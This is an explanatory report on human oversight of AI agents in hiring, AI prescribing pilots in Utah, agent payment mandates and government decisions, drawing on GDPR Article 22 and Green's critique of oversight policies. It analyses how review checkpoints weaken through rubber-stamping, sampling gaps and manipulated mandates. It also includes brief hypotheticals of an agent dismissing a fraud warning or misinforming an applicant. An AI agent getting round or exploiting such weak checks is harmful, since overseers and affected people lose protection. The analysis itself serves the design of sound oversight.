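The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human step in, and can contest the decision.

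A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if an employee clicks "approve". Guidelines that EU data protection regulators adopted in 2018 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and to consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated. A company whose recruiter approves every ranking without reading it could therefore be breaking the law, even if its logs show that a person approved each one.

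In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to steps before the final decision, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender makes the final choice.

Suppose a hiring agent sorts 1,000 applications and shows the recruiter the best 20. The recruiter reads all 20 carefully and invites five people. Nobody reviewed the step that eliminated the other 980, but under the court's reasoning that step is probably a decision in its own right.

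It can be hard to say which tool call in a chain was the decision. An agent might look up an applicant's name, open a page about someone else, note a gap in employment and lower a score. None of these calls has a significant effect by itself. A company could instead put the review at the last point where someone could still change the applicant's result. In the example, that is before the cut to 20 candidates.

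### Hiring: X0PA's two checkpoints

X0PA, whose recruitment agents are among IMDA's case studies, reserves shortlisting and final selection for recruiters and hiring managers. They see a matching score for each candidate and the agent's reasons for the ranking, and they can override its recommendations.

The company also trains recruiters to recognise where the agents tend to fail. An agent may misread an unusual career path or be less confident about a candidate with little recorded history. Interviewing agents may miss context, such as how people in a field normally talk. This training is more useful than a general warning about automation bias because recruiters learn which candidates deserve a second look.

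The effect of the shortlisting checkpoint depends on which candidates the recruiters look at. If they start at the top of the ranking and stop when they have enough good candidates, they will rarely see someone with an unusual career whom the agent ranked 600th. The stated reasons don't help much either, since they may not be what determined the score.

X0PA introduced its agents gradually and uses recruiters' overrides and other feedback to refine them. Nothing in the case study suggests that the two checkpoints will disappear as the agents improve. But feedback can also limit what the system learns, because recruiters read about the candidates the agent ranked high. They correct rankings that were too high, while good candidates ranked too low may never show up in the feedback.

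A company could reduce this problem by having recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked applications without seeing the scores. If 5% of low-ranked candidates deserved an interview, a sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one, though the recruiter would still have to recognise them.

### Medicine: Utah's staged review

Utah has specified in advance how physicians' review of an AI system will loosen. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates a field can together temporarily relax a state rule for one company. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in which its AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. The company calls the pilot the first of its kind in the United States. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the AI chooses a treatment from a preapproved list.

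ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports the company's description of the three stages:

| Stage | Patients and minimum length | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100; four weeks | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500; eight weeks | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
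| 3 | No number given | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

Accounts of the pilot differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. The company's version is probably right, since it largely matches the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

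To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, no missed "hard stops" and written approval from the state. Hard stops are fixed rules that block a prescription or pass the patient to a person. They cover patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and those with severe acne. The AI can't prescribe anything taken by mouth. Like the rules in an agent's harness, hard stops apply however confident the AI is, but they rely on patients answering the questionnaire truthfully.

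The thresholds are less demanding than they sound. If 100 patients have no serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If there is agreement in 95 of 100 cases, the long-run rate could be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations before the pilot, so it expected to pass.

The agreement rate also has the same weakness as the override rate. Suppose the AI chooses badly for five of the first 100 patients. Physicians who notice all five mistakes will agree with it 95% of the time, which is just enough for the pilot to qualify, while physicians who notice only one will agree 99% of the time. Careless reviewing would make the AI look better and let it act alone sooner.

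Using two physicians should help, although both could miss the same thing if they rely on the same photographs and answers. The test would be stronger if they wrote down their own choice of treatment before seeing the AI's. Independent auditors will also examine the decision logs and test the safeguards, and these checks don't depend on the physicians' attention.

By the last stage, most errors will reach patients before anyone reviews them. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten were unsuitable, the 10% sample would have about a 35% chance of missing all ten. This may be acceptable for an acne cream, because the patient can usually stop using it and a reported side effect triggers a review of that case. The same schedule would be reckless for a drug whose harm is permanent or takes years to appear.

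Utah's plan also has a procedure for returning control to physicians, and it is more specific than what most companies have for their office agents. Nolla must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours. The AI then stops prescribing alone, and physicians resume reviewing every prescription.

Every prescription is issued under a physician's licence, though in the later stages the physician may not have read it. Whether physicians can fairly be held responsible for prescriptions they never saw depends on how much say they had over the limits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company, Nolla, from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of use. It also makes clear that the state doesn't endorse the product.

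The objections began with an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting that each refill needs a clinical reassessment, for example to check for side effects or new drug interactions. They also complained that the state had gone ahead without consulting them. The board now has a working group that comments on proposals.

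The state has since tightened one of Doctronic's conditions. Originally, the pilot could ask to drop advance review after 250 prescriptions in total. It covered 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so the threshold averaged fewer than two prescriptions per drug. Each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own. The change is sensible because an AI that handles blood pressure tablets well may still do badly with antidepressants.

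Utah can relax only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal approval, and whether federal law allows only licensed humans to prescribe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replies that its pilots don't interfere with federal authority, which doesn't answer either question.

### Payments: what a signature can prove

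An agent that makes payments can work under a mandate, which is a person's digitally signed statement of what the agent may buy or pay. The person's device signs the mandate with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone later changes even one digit of the amount, the check fails.

IMDA suggests using standard protocols when agents handle financial transactions. One is the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025. In its original design, what the person signs depends on whether they are present:

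- A user who is present sees the final basket and price and signs a "cart mandate". This is action approval, with proof of exactly what the user approved.
- A user who will be away signs an "intent mandate" beforehand, with conditions such as a maximum price. The agent can then buy concert tickets, for instance, the moment they go on sale. This is closer to plan approval.

A separate "payment mandate" shows the bank and card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present, so they can decide whether to treat the payment with more suspicion.

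Suppose the finance manager signs a mandate to pay a supplier $5,000 into the account the company has used for ten years. If the agent then tries to pay the thief's account, the payment won't match the mandate and the bank can refuse it. But if the agent has already switched to the thief's account number when it prepares the mandate, the manager will sign a false mandate. The signature will be valid, and it may make the manager's position worse because it proves that they agreed. It would help more if the supplier also had to sign its bank details with a key the company already knew, because the thief couldn't produce that signature.

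The terms also need to limit the total an agent can pay. If the only limit is $1,000 per payment, an agent could send 20 payments of $900 and lose $18,000 without breaking any rule.

With Terminal 3's payroll agent, only the human resources director sets the monthly terms that the hardware enforces. The director sees which employees and amounts those terms cover, but not every transfer. Control could weaken unnoticed if the director raised the ceiling after a busy month and never lowered it. The monthly renewal is therefore useful only if someone checks the old numbers.

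Some payment law already works much like a mandate. When a customer approves an electronic payment online, EU rules generally require the bank to show the amount and payee and tie the approval to both. If either changes, the approval is void. Customers can exempt payees they trust, which saves time but resembles clicking "always allow".

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before making a transfer, and warn the payer if it doesn't. The check could well have exposed the thief's account. However, a business that submits many payments as one package, such as a weekly run of supplier invoices, can opt out of it. A company that lets an agent prepare its payments has a good reason not to opt out. It also has to make sure that the warning reaches a person, since an agent that believes the thief's note may dismiss the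 warning.

### Government: decisions people can't take elsewhere

Someone who needs housing benefit has only one place to apply, so some countries reserve certain official decisions for people. Germany's administrative procedure law, for example, allows a fully automated decision only if a specific law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. A computer may calculate a fee from a fixed table, but an official must decide whether someone's circumstances justify an exception.

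Such rules work best when there is a clear moment of decision. *Governing with agentic AI*, a post by the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026), describes agents that plan their own steps while a person sets the goal and the boundaries. The group's members, who come from several governments, believe the technology is advancing faster than the arrangements needed to keep it safe and trustworthy. The post gives their own views rather than those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and it describes a shared problem more than it proposes rules.

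The *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) gives more practical advice. The Urban Institute, an American research organisation, published it for state and local agencies. Its four principles are to define the agent's purpose and measure its success, provide oversight and ownership, minimise known risks, and create an accessible audit trail. In a benefits office that followed these principles, a named official would be in charge of the agent, and others could later find out what it did. The playbook gives separate guidance on agents for staff and agents for the public. It also explains how to review different types of change to an agent, which is when control is most likely to loosen unintentionally.

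The playbook is for people who build agents for non-experts. It isn't meant for an agency that buys a general AI tool for all its staff, although an employee could probably use such a tool to start automating casework. The playbook also accepts that small teams won't meet every goal, and asks them to record which ones they left out and why. That record would be useful to an auditor, but it wouldn't by itself protect the person applying for benefits.

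Agents that help people apply for benefits raise a problem that neither the German rule nor Article 22 clearly covers. Suppose an agent wrongly tells a mother that she earns too much for childcare support, and she gives up. The office hasn't refused her, so there may be no decision for an official to review or for her to appeal. To find such cases, the office would have to follow up with people who abandoned their applications and check what the agent told them.

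### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green's doubts about human overseers come from *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that officials may depart from the software's advice, and others demand that human involvement be meaningful. Green thinks the promise of oversight also does harm, because it makes it easier for governments to adopt software they shouldn't use.

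An agency might buy an agent with a poor record of judging disability claims and answer critics by promising that an official will have to approve every refusal. The official might have four minutes per case and agree with nearly all the refusals. When the errors are discovered, the agency can blame the official, and the vendor can point out that its product only made recommendations. Without the promise of oversight, the agency might have had to fix the agent or stop using it.

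Green wants to move the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it.

One reply is that people do more than catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles for them, including giving reasons for a decision, treating the person affected with dignity, and keeping things going when the software fails. An official who is bad at spotting a wrong refusal among hundreds may still be good at listening to a claimant who disputes one. This strongly supports the right to human intervention in Article 22, where the claimant gives the official new information. It gives little support to a rule that an official must approve each refusal beforehand, because the official then has only what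 the agent provides.

Utah's pilot meets some of Green's demands. The state publishes its agreements, makes a company earn each reduction in review and can end a pilot at any time. But officials approve the pilots without a public vote, and they mainly require evidence that physicians agree with the AI. Before the state lets the AI prescribe without physicians, Green's test would also require evidence about the physicians themselves, such as how many deliberately wrong prescriptions they catch during the first stage.
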